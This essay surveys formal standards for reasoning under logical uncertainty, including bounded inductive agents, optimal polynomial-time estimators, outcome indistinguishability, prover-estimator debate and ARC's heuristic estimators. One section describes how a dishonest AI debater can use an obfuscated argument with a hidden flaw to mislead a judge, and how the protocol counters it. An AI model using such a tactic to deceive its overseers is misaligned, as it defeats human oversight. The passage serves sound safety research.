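A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't act on them. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the obvious way to build an agent from one, having it choose the option with the highest expected reward according to the prices, fails because bets about options the agent doesn't take are never settled. Suppose the prices imply a reward of 0.3 from a new option that would really pay 0.8, and the agent takes a safe 0.5 every time. No bet on the new option's reward is ever settled, so the mistake can last forever. Choosing at random occasionally would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require an agent to randomize.

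"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" proposes a different standard, for "boundedly rational inductive agents". The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, it picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't learn what rewards the other options would have given. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it.

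The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must justify rejecting it by following its recommendations in infinitely many test rounds and finding that the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a bet on π. In round t, the agent can take either a known payment x, which may change from round to round, or a payment equal to the 2ᵗth binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly x. Because the payment always matches the promise, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit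 and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this lower bound to 0.5 in the limit.

The agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of x and 0.5, and since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average. If the digits are unpredictable, it can do so only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known payment when x is above 0.5, in all but a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero.

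An auction can produce such an agent:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it can't afford that much.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Each hypothesis gets a small allowance.

Suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 5 promises 0.9 but delivers 0.4. Ignoring allowances, it loses 0.5 each time it wins the bidding. After nine wins, it can bid only 0.5, and a hypothesis that promises and delivers 0.6 outbids it. Allowances ensure that every hypothesis can eventually afford another chance. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks toward zero, so the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run.

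The auction takes far less computation than LIA. If the hypotheses need at most about t² steps in round t, the agent can run in about t² log t steps, and any other factor that grows without limit can replace log t. But some extra factor is necessary. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, outside some trivial cases, no agent that runs within a given time limit can meet the standard for all hypotheses that run within the same limit.

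The standard also gives sensible answers when an option's value depends on the agent's own choice. In one example, option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew all the logical facts would have no stable choice, because whichever option it knew it would choose, the other would look better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A almost always, because the hypothesis that predicts 0.5 for A is always correct.

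The main advantage for an agent that must choose is that it has to try options before dismissing them. But it only has to estimate rewards, and need not have coherent credences about mathematics. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of the standard could require both. The agent also learns to maximize only the current reward, ignoring how its choice might affect later decisions.

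There is still no deadline by which the agent must do well. It may do arbitrarily badly in any finite number of rounds, provided this doesn't worsen its performance in later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation, and say that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture.

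## Can accuracy be judged against the best that fast computation can do?

Accuracy can be judged this way if we average it over a large family of questions instead of judging it one question at a time. A reasoner then does well if no fast program has a noticeably lower average error on the same family. Some versions of this standard give a guarantee straight away, which the logical induction criterion does not. But someone has to choose the family, and a single conjecture such as Goldbach's doesn't determine which one to use.

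### Average error over many questions

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with a bet about a passing car. Its license plate is 7614829, and a friend who is only guessing offers you odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, which raises the probability that it is prime from about 6% to about 22%. At these odds the bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1/11, so you accept. (You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

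The 22% can't be the frequency with which this particular number is prime. But we can judge the method that produced it by its record on many numbers. Let the questions of size k come from some probability distribution, such as an even choice among all k-digit numbers. Write f = 1 if the answer to a question is yes and f = 0 if it is no, write P for a program's estimate, and write E[...] for the average over questions of size k. Kosoy calls P an optimal polynomial-time estimator if it runs in polynomial time and, for every other program Q that does,

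E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks toward 0 as k grows. In one strict version, it has to shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other fixed power.

The license plate example doesn't strictly fit this definition. Polynomial-time algorithms can determine whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator would output 0 or 1. To get 22%, we would need a tighter limit on computation.

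### Errors that no fast test can predict

An estimator is close to optimal exactly when no fast program can detect where its estimates are too high or too low. Let a test S be a fast program that gives every question a number between −1 and 1, and let c = E[(f − P)S] be its correlation with the errors. If c is positive, the estimates tend to be too low where S is high. A rival could exploit this by using Q = P + cS, which has an error of

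E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2c² + c²E[S²] ≤ E[(P − f)²] − c².

So if no rival's error is more than ε lower than P's, no test can have a correlation larger than √ε. For example, if the best rival's error is at most 0.0001 lower than P's, no correlation exceeds 0.01.

The converse also holds. Suppose no test has a correlation larger than ε, and take any fast rival Q. The difference P − Q is itself a test, because a fast program can run both and subtract. Expanding the squares gives

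E[(P − f)²] = E[(Q − f)²] − E[(P − Q)²] + 2E[(P − f)(P − Q)].

The last term is at most 2ε, so P's error is at most 2ε above Q's.

Calibration follows from choosing a suitable test. Let S be 1 when the estimate is between 0.7 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Kosoy shows that if a share α of all questions get such estimates, the average error on those questions is at most about √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001 and α = 1/4, the bound is 0.02, so between 68% and 82% of the answers to those questions are yes. The bound is weak when such estimates are rare.

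Two optimal estimators P and Q for the same family must also nearly agree. Their difference P − Q has almost no correlation with each estimator's errors, and subtracting the two correlations leaves E[(P − Q)²], which must therefore be small. By contrast, accuracy dominance over personally possible worlds allowed a credence of either 1/10 or 0.91 that a distant digit is a 7.

### Random positions in π

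Suppose each question of size k is whether the digit of π at a random k-digit position is a 7. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, always estimating 1/10 gives an average squared error of 0.09. If the digits are also pseudorandom, no fast test correlates with the errors, so 1/10 is optimal among fast estimates.

Suppose instead that 12% of the digits at positions ending in 3 were 7s. A rival algorithm that output 0.12 at those positions and 0.10 elsewhere would lower the average error by 0.1 × 0.02² = 0.00004. If the pattern continued for larger k, the constant 1/10 would not be optimal.

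Nobody has proved that the digits are pseudorandom in this sense. Kosoy proves a similar result using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone picks a random string of bits, applies the function, and reveals the output along with a random selection of positions in the original string. The task is to estimate the probability that the original string has an odd number of 1s at those positions. If the function is one-way and never gives the same output for two different inputs, always estimating 1/2 is optimal.

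This works only if there are many questions of each size. Suppose the only question of size k were whether the 10ᵏth digit is a 7. At each size, either the program that always answers 0 (no) or the one that always answers 1 (yes) would have no error. The definition compares programs separately at each size, so an optimal estimator would have to do nearly as well as whichever program is right, which would require determining whether each digit is a 7. A logical inductor can price the same claims at 10 cents because a trader's gains on some days have to make up for its losses on others.

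### When does an optimal estimator exist?

The same argument proves that some families have no optimal estimator. If all questions of a given size have the same yes-or-no answer, an optimal estimator has to be nearly perfect, so none exists if the answers are too hard to compute.

The estimator can avoid this problem if it may use advice, an extra string of information that depends on the size of the questions but not on the particular question. Kosoy proves that every family then has an optimal estimator in a somewhat weaker sense, in which the excess error need only be small on a weighted average over time limits. The advice need only grow with the logarithm of the time limit. It contains the best short program for questions of that size, which the estimator runs. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the advice, and in some cases no computation could find it. When a computation can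 find it, Kosoy suggests viewing the advice as the result of slow preparation that makes fast answers possible later.

The estimator needs no advice if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers. For instance, a program can multiply two large random primes, and the question can be whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This may be hard to answer from the product alone, but the program can easily compute the answer because it picked the primes. The estimator generates a sample of such questions, tries every short program on them, and uses the one with the lowest average error. This theorem doesn't help with very distant digits of π, because no known method can produce them quickly.

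### Predictions that look like the truth

Optimal estimators share a weakness with logical inductors. The definition concerns only what happens as k grows, so an estimator may do badly on any finite number of sizes. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose a standard with an explicit error limit. They had in mind predictions about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years, but their definition also covers outcomes fully determined in advance, as mathematical answers are.

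A test A receives a question and an answer, and either accepts or rejects. The answer is either the true one or a simulated one, which is "yes" with the probability that the predictor gave. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a chosen class,

|Pr[A accepts the true answer] − Pr[A accepts the simulated answer]| ≤ ε.

If we count accepting as 1 and rejecting as 0, the difference between these probabilities is E[(f − P)S], where S is A's verdict on "yes" minus its verdict on "no". This is the same correlation as before, but now both the correlation and the tests have definite limits.

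The guarantee extends to decisions. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) considers tests that compare a rival's decision with the best decision according to the predictor's estimates. On simulated answers, the rival can't do better on average, because the estimates are exactly right for those answers. If the test's average result differs by at most ε between simulated and true answers, the rival can do at most ε better on the true ones.

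Dwork and colleagues distinguish tests by how much access they have to the predictor. If the tests have access to its estimate for each question, outcome indistinguishability is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in some collection as well as overall. Suppose a predictor gives 200 programs a 50% chance of crashing, and 100 of them crash. It is calibrated on these programs, but if 80 of the 100 programs with loops crash and only 20 of the 100 without loops do, it is not multicalibrated for those two groups. Tests without access to the estimates require only multi-accuracy, which means that the average estimate within each group matches the actual frequency in that group.

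We can build such a predictor by repeated correction. We start with an estimate of 1/2 for every question, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Whenever some test has a correlation larger than ε in absolute value, we add ε times that test to the estimates, or subtract it if the correlation is negative. Each correction lowers the error by at least ε², so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 2,500 when ε = 0.01.

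Each correction adds a copy of a test to the predictor. From this, Dwork and colleagues prove that if the tests are circuits of size s, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² is enough. The predictor needs to be much larger if the tests can also query it on other questions or read its code. With q such queries, their bound on its size is s × q^(O(1/ε²)), and they show that no polynomial bound is possible under plausible assumptions.

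*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) describes the result as sorting any family of yes-or-no questions into about 1/ε groups. Within each group, small tests can barely tell the true answers from tosses of a biased coin. If the digits of π are pseudorandom, a single group is enough for the question "is this digit a 7?", with a coin that lands "yes" with probability 1/10. The bound on the number of groups rises steeply with the number of possible answers. For ℓ-bit answers, it is about (1/ε)^(2^ℓ − 1), so for a decimal digit, which takes four bits, it is about (1/ε)^15. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists finding efficient and meaningful definitions of calibration for more than two outcomes as an open problem.

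Making the corrections also requires knowing some true answers. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of answered questions needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε³ when the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly a million answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In mathematics, each answer may take a long computation.

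### Tests and traders

A test is also a betting strategy. If S is the number of $1 shares a trader buys at price P, its profit on a question is (f − P)S, and the correlation is its average profit. With ε = 0.01, outcome indistinguishability therefore means that no test in the class can make more than a cent per question on average by trading at most one share each time.

| | Logical inductor | Optimal estimator | Outcome-indistinguishable predictor |
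|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Polynomial-time traders | Polynomial-time programs | Tests in a chosen class, such as circuits up to a stated size |
| Requirement | No trader with limited risk makes unlimited profits | Excess average error shrinks toward 0 | Average profit per question is at most ε |
| Questions | Every sentence of a formal language | A distribution for each size | One distribution |
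| Start of the guarantee | After an unknown number of days | At an unknown size | Immediately |

The immediate guarantee is an advantage, but it holds only on average. The 10^100th digit of π is one of 9 × 10^100 digits whose positions are 101-digit numbers. A predictor could give a probability of 0.91 that this digit is a 7 and 1/10 that each of the others is, and its average error would hardly change. So this standard doesn't require a credence of 1/10 for that digit either. But it supports using a general method that gives 1/10 for such digits, and a reasoner would need a reason to make an exception for one of them.

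### Which family does a conjecture belong to?

The choice of distribution matters less if the families overlap heavily. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator stays optimal when a fast program selects some of the questions, but the permitted excess error grows as the selection shrinks. If the program keeps 1% of the questions, the permitted excess is 100 times as large. For a single question among 10^100, the permitted excess is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

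A bet on the license plate can be settled in a predictable amount of time. Kosoy contrasts it with the conjecture that there are no odd perfect numbers. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does.) If the conjecture is true, no search will confirm it, and nobody knows whether a proof exists or how long finding one would take. Kosoy finds it much less clear that such a claim has a meaningful probability.

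We could place the conjecture in a family of claims ourselves, but it belongs to several, including claims that no number has a certain property, claims that have survived a long search for counterexamples, and claims that most experts believe. If 60% of the claims in one family are true and 95% in another, the best constant estimates are 0.60 and 0.95, and minimizing average error gives no reason to choose one family over the other. This is less of a problem for someone who keeps receiving questions from the same source, since those questions form a natural family.

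### Probabilities for the parts of a long argument

Researchers have used outcome indistinguishability to design debates between AI systems. In one form of debate, one system defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, and an opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

A dishonest debater can exploit these rules with an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and the debater claims that x is prime. He divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. A fast test shows that x is not prime, so both sides know that at least one of these claims is false. But the opponent would have to factor x to find out which.

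Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent express uncertainty instead:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability to each combination of truth values for them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way, and the estimator's new probabilities imply a new value for it. The prover gains if the value has moved in the predicted direction and loses if it has moved the other way. In the last round, human judgment supplies the value.

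Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and by 0.01 after another round of the same kind. The prover can't gain much, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

In general, the prover acts as the test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any fixed prover there is an estimator whose probabilities that prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. A dishonest prover therefore can't do well against it. For an honest prover to win, the theorem makes three assumptions:

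- The question breaks down into d levels of q subclaims, ending in claims that human judgment settles correctly.
- The prover can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up.
- The argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ = 4. By contrast, a proof that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100, because exactly one step could always fail even if each has only a 1% chance of failing.

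An honest prover can then expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, whatever the estimator does. The estimator can limit a prover who is right on a fraction a of questions to an average payoff of a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is as small as the estimator's computation allows. This limit doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover can't profit from an unstable argument, although an honest one may lose. Three additional authors found an error in the original paper's main theorem and corrected it in a version dated July 2026. That version defines stability by each subclaim's overall probability, not its probability given other subclaims.

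Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but their upper bound on that effort is large. The bound is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. If ρ = 4, d = 3 and q = 6, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, so η must be below 0.1/256 to guarantee that a prover who is right 90% of the time earns less. The factor 2^(3q)/η² is then more than 10^12. A practical estimator might need far less effort, since this is only an upper bound.

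The proof also doesn't give a practical way to build the estimator, because it relies on repeated corrections that each require true answers that might take exponential time to compute. In practice, training would have to find a good estimator some other way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out another problem, which is that honest debaters can still reveal information they shouldn't.

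The stability condition suits arguments that combine many pieces of evidence better than it suits mathematical proofs, where one false step can invalidate the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and use probabilities for the rest.

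## Can an argument short of a proof fix a probability?

An argument short of a proof can fix a probability, but only until someone finds another argument that changes it. When number theorists can't calculate a quantity, they often estimate it by treating the parts of the problem as unrelated unless they see a connection. This gives a probability for a single conjecture without placing it in a family of similar claims.

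### The random model of the primes

In 1936, Harald Cramér modeled the primes as a random set that contains each large whole number n with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use this kind of reasoning to estimate the number of twin prime pairs up to N. About 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about 1 in (ln N)² numbers, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. This estimate grows without limit as N does, so it supports the twin prime conjecture.

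For N = 100 million, the formula gives about 295,000 pairs. Smaller numbers are more often prime, so it is better to add up 1/(ln n)² for each n, which gives about 333,500.

But whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is odd, then x + 2 is not divisible by 2 either, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by other small primes has the opposite effect. For example, of the three possible remainders when x is divided by 3, only a remainder of 2 leaves neither x nor x + 2 divisible by 3.

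| Prime p | Chance that p divides neither number, if independent | True chance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 |

Multiplying the corrections for all primes gives about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 440,368. The published count of twin primes below 100 million is 440,312, so the estimate is off by about 1 part in 8,000.

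Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, reports that the statistician Weijie Su used an OpenAI model to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, improving on the long-standing record of 246. Su says that a proof of the twin prime conjecture is still a long way off, because current methods face a structural barrier that finer calculation can't remove.

### Chance and overlooked connections

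An estimate like this can be wrong by chance. The model predicts one or two pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. This is mildly surprising but doesn't count against the method.

An argument short of a proof can also be wrong because of a connection nobody has noticed. The uncorrected argument also implies that, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities from these arguments account only for chance, not for the possibility of overlooking something.

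Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is above 2. For a given a, there are a possible values of b no larger than a, and each sum aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. About (2^(1/n) − 1) × a of the aⁿ numbers in that range are nth powers. If the sums and the powers are unrelated, the expected number of solutions for that a is

a × (2^(1/n) − 1) × a / aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2).

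For n = 4, this is about 0.19/a², and Christiano and colleagues put the chance of any solution at 2.8%. Their estimate falls to 2.3% after they check a = 6 and find no solutions, then to 1.4% once they account for multiples of a solution also being solutions. Two further corrections raise it to 2.2%. After checking a modest number of cases, they are 99.99% confident that there are no solutions for any n above 3.

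For n = 3, the expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a. The sum over all a grows without limit, so the same method gives a solution probability 1. It predicts about three solutions for a up to a million, but there are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. A formula that turns any solution into a larger one explains why. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

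Such reversals seem to be rare. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The simple argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### From arguments to an estimator

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this practice into a general method. Under the presumption of independence, if we know of no connection between A and B, we should multiply our estimates of their probabilities to estimate the probability that both are true. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated much the same rule in 2012, but applying it still takes judgment.

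Assuming independence does not by itself fix a probability, because reasonable ways of applying the assumption can give different answers. The density of primes is an example. A number x is prime if no smaller prime p divides it, and p divides about 1 in p numbers. If we treat divisibility by different primes as independent and multiply the factors 1 − 1/p for every prime up to x, we get a density of about 0.56/ln x. But we only need to check primes up to √x, and multiplying only those factors gives about 1.12/ln x. The true density is about 1/ln x, so the first estimate is too low and the second is too high.

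A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a formal description of a quantity Y and a list of arguments π₁, ..., πₘ, and returns a best guess for Y, written G(Y | π₁, ..., πₘ). Like a proof checker, it doesn't look for arguments itself, but unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, even with no arguments.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

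The 2022 paper proposes six requirements:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Given a proof that X is at least 0, some corresponding argument keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
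- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

A simple estimator can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, even though the four products must add up to 1.

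### Conflicts among the requirements

The best candidate that Christiano and colleagues describe is cumulant propagation. It works through a calculation step by step, tracking averages and how quantities vary together, and treats any relationship it doesn't track as zero. It meets every requirement except respect for proofs.

Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Arguments show that the average of XY is 0.9 and the average of YZ is 0.9, but no argument covers XZ. Cumulant propagation sets the average of XZ to 0. Its estimate for the square of X − 2Y + Z is then

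1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative.

Replacing the −1.2 with 0 would discard the information behind the estimate, and a simple version of this fix would break the rule for sums. Ignoring the known relationships would avoid the problem, but it could lead the estimator to ignore nearly everything. A better default here is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y. The average of XZ is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes 0.42. But this repairs only one example, and Christiano and colleagues still had no general rule that respects proofs and keeps the other properties.

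The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, before the estimator receives the proof about √101, its estimate of its later estimate should equal its current one, 90. An estimator could meet this condition trivially by treating questions about its own output as a special case. The paper therefore also considers average errors over a known distribution of problems, and requires them to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. This is close to the standard for optimal estimators, but meeting it exactly can take a lot of computation. For products of related bell-curve variables, computing an estimator of this kind that is linear in the predictors is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a satisfiability problem.

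### Selected arguments

Valid arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it.

Someone who chooses which arguments to present can deliberately move an estimate away from the truth using only correct proofs. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, so the true sum is 0, and a reasoner estimates each term at 0 until its value is proved. An advocate can move the reasoner's estimate of the sum from 0 to 100 by proving the values of 100 positive terms, or to −100 by proving the values of 100 negative terms instead.

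One reply is that opponents can add their own arguments, since the estimator considers all the arguments together. Given all 1,000 proofs, its estimate would be right. But there may be too many arguments for anyone to finish adding them, and Christiano and colleagues give examples in which the selection of arguments keeps estimates from becoming reasonable in any finite time.

Another reply is that selection misleads someone who generalizes from examples more than it misleads a heuristic estimator of the kind Christiano and colleagues prefer. After seeing 100 positive terms, someone who generalizes might estimate the sum at 1,000. The heuristic estimator changes its estimates only for the terms that the proofs cover.

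They also propose testing an estimator on well-understood cases such as twin primes. Some formal version of the standard argument should keep the estimate near the accepted value, whatever misleading arguments anyone adds. This is a sensible goal, but they knew of no estimator that meets it. Until one does, a heuristic probability depends partly on who supplied the arguments.

### Do coincidences need reasons?

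We can trust the presumption of independence more if its failures always have causes that someone could find. A similar idea, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, is that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Gowers uses it to explain why mathematicians believe that every digit is equally frequent in π. They see no sign of a reason for some digits to be more frequent than others, especially a reason whose effect would not show up in the first million digits.

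The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Decades later, mathematicians found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers together should split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so more of the primes themselves have to leave a remainder of 3.

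Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments.

Christiano and colleagues consider the consistency of strong axiom systems the best candidate for a counterexample. There are infinitely many possible proofs from the standard axioms of set theory, and if each had an independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would. Mathematicians nevertheless trust these axioms. The axioms' structure may explain why they are consistent, but Christiano and colleagues say nobody can settle this without a clearer idea of what counts as a heuristic argument.

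The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to verify the behavior of AI systems, turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10^445.

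The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program can check explanations of this coincidence. The program receives a circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, and for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. The program may accept a few circuits that lack the property, so the advice can be much weaker than a proof.

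Hilton, one of ARC's researchers, explains that not every unlikely event needs a reason. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance, about ten should occur by luck, so only a clear excess would need explaining. Neyman reports experiments in which small circuits with the property had obvious structure that explained it, but structure could be harder to find in larger circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an additional plausible assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. None of this shows that the conjecture is true.

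### Estimating a network without running it

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. Sampling can't easily measure very rare behavior. For example, telling whether a circuit outputs 1 with probability 2^−256 or 2^−512 would take about 2^256 runs, but an argument from the circuit's structure may settle the question quickly. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, reports that methods that look inside a model beat simple sampling at estimating small probabilities.

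The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with a function λ that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2^30. Suppose we calculate λ for 1,000 of them, and the values add up to −40. Sampling estimates the average as −40/1,000 = −0.04. An estimator that treats the values as balanced and unrelated uses 0 for each unchecked value, so its estimate is −40/2^30, or about −0.00000004.

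If the presumption is right, the true average should be around 1/√(2^30), or 0.00003, in size, so the structural estimate is far closer. The Riemann hypothesis implies that for large N such averages are barely larger than 1/√N. The MoveTheNeedle.news article *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. That proof confirmed the estimate's main assumption.

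ARC's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks in which each unit adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the total. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of such a network when its weights are random and its inputs follow a bell curve. The method uses cumulant propagation, which derives a description of each layer's signals from the description of the previous layer's.

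For example, suppose a unit multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by running the unit on 10,000 random inputs would give a typical error of 0.03. In later layers the signals are related and no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method has to track more of their relationships.

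The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that are made without running the network and are more accurate than sampling for wide networks, both in theory and in practice. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, because it covers networks before any training. According to the blogger jamesrahenry, ARC has also offered more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimators.

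A trained network has structure that a random one lacks, and an estimator would need arguments that describe that structure. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not fully understand even one nontrivial problem of this type. There may also be an obstacle in principle, since most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC hopes to get around this by recording structure as training creates it.

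### Structure and track record

A logical inductor learns to assign probabilities to sentences by giving more weight to traders that have made money. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would not automatically raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture on seeing the argument that N and N + 2 are both prime with probability roughly 1/(ln N)². It would learn to give such arguments weight only after they had predicted other results well. A heuristic estimator would derive its estimate from the definition of the primes and use counts of actual twin primes only as a check.

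Still, people trust the presumption of independence largely because of its record, including its close estimate of the 440,312 twin prime pairs below 10^8. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and say they have noticed that a method works and want to know what it is. The record is a reason to trust the method's estimates for claims that have no record of their own.

On this account, if no argument favors any digit, the default credence that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7 is 1/10, even if nobody ever asks about another digit. None of the six requirements implies this default, which comes from a separate presumption that the ten possibilities are equally likely. Christiano and colleagues also use this presumption when they count an unknown digit of √101 as 4.5.

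## How should a reasoner predict its own beliefs and outputs?

A reasoner should treat its own future beliefs and outputs much like the results of any other long calculation, but it can't always know them exactly. A prediction can change the belief or output it is about, and then there may be no accurate prediction, or more than one.

### "My price is below one half"

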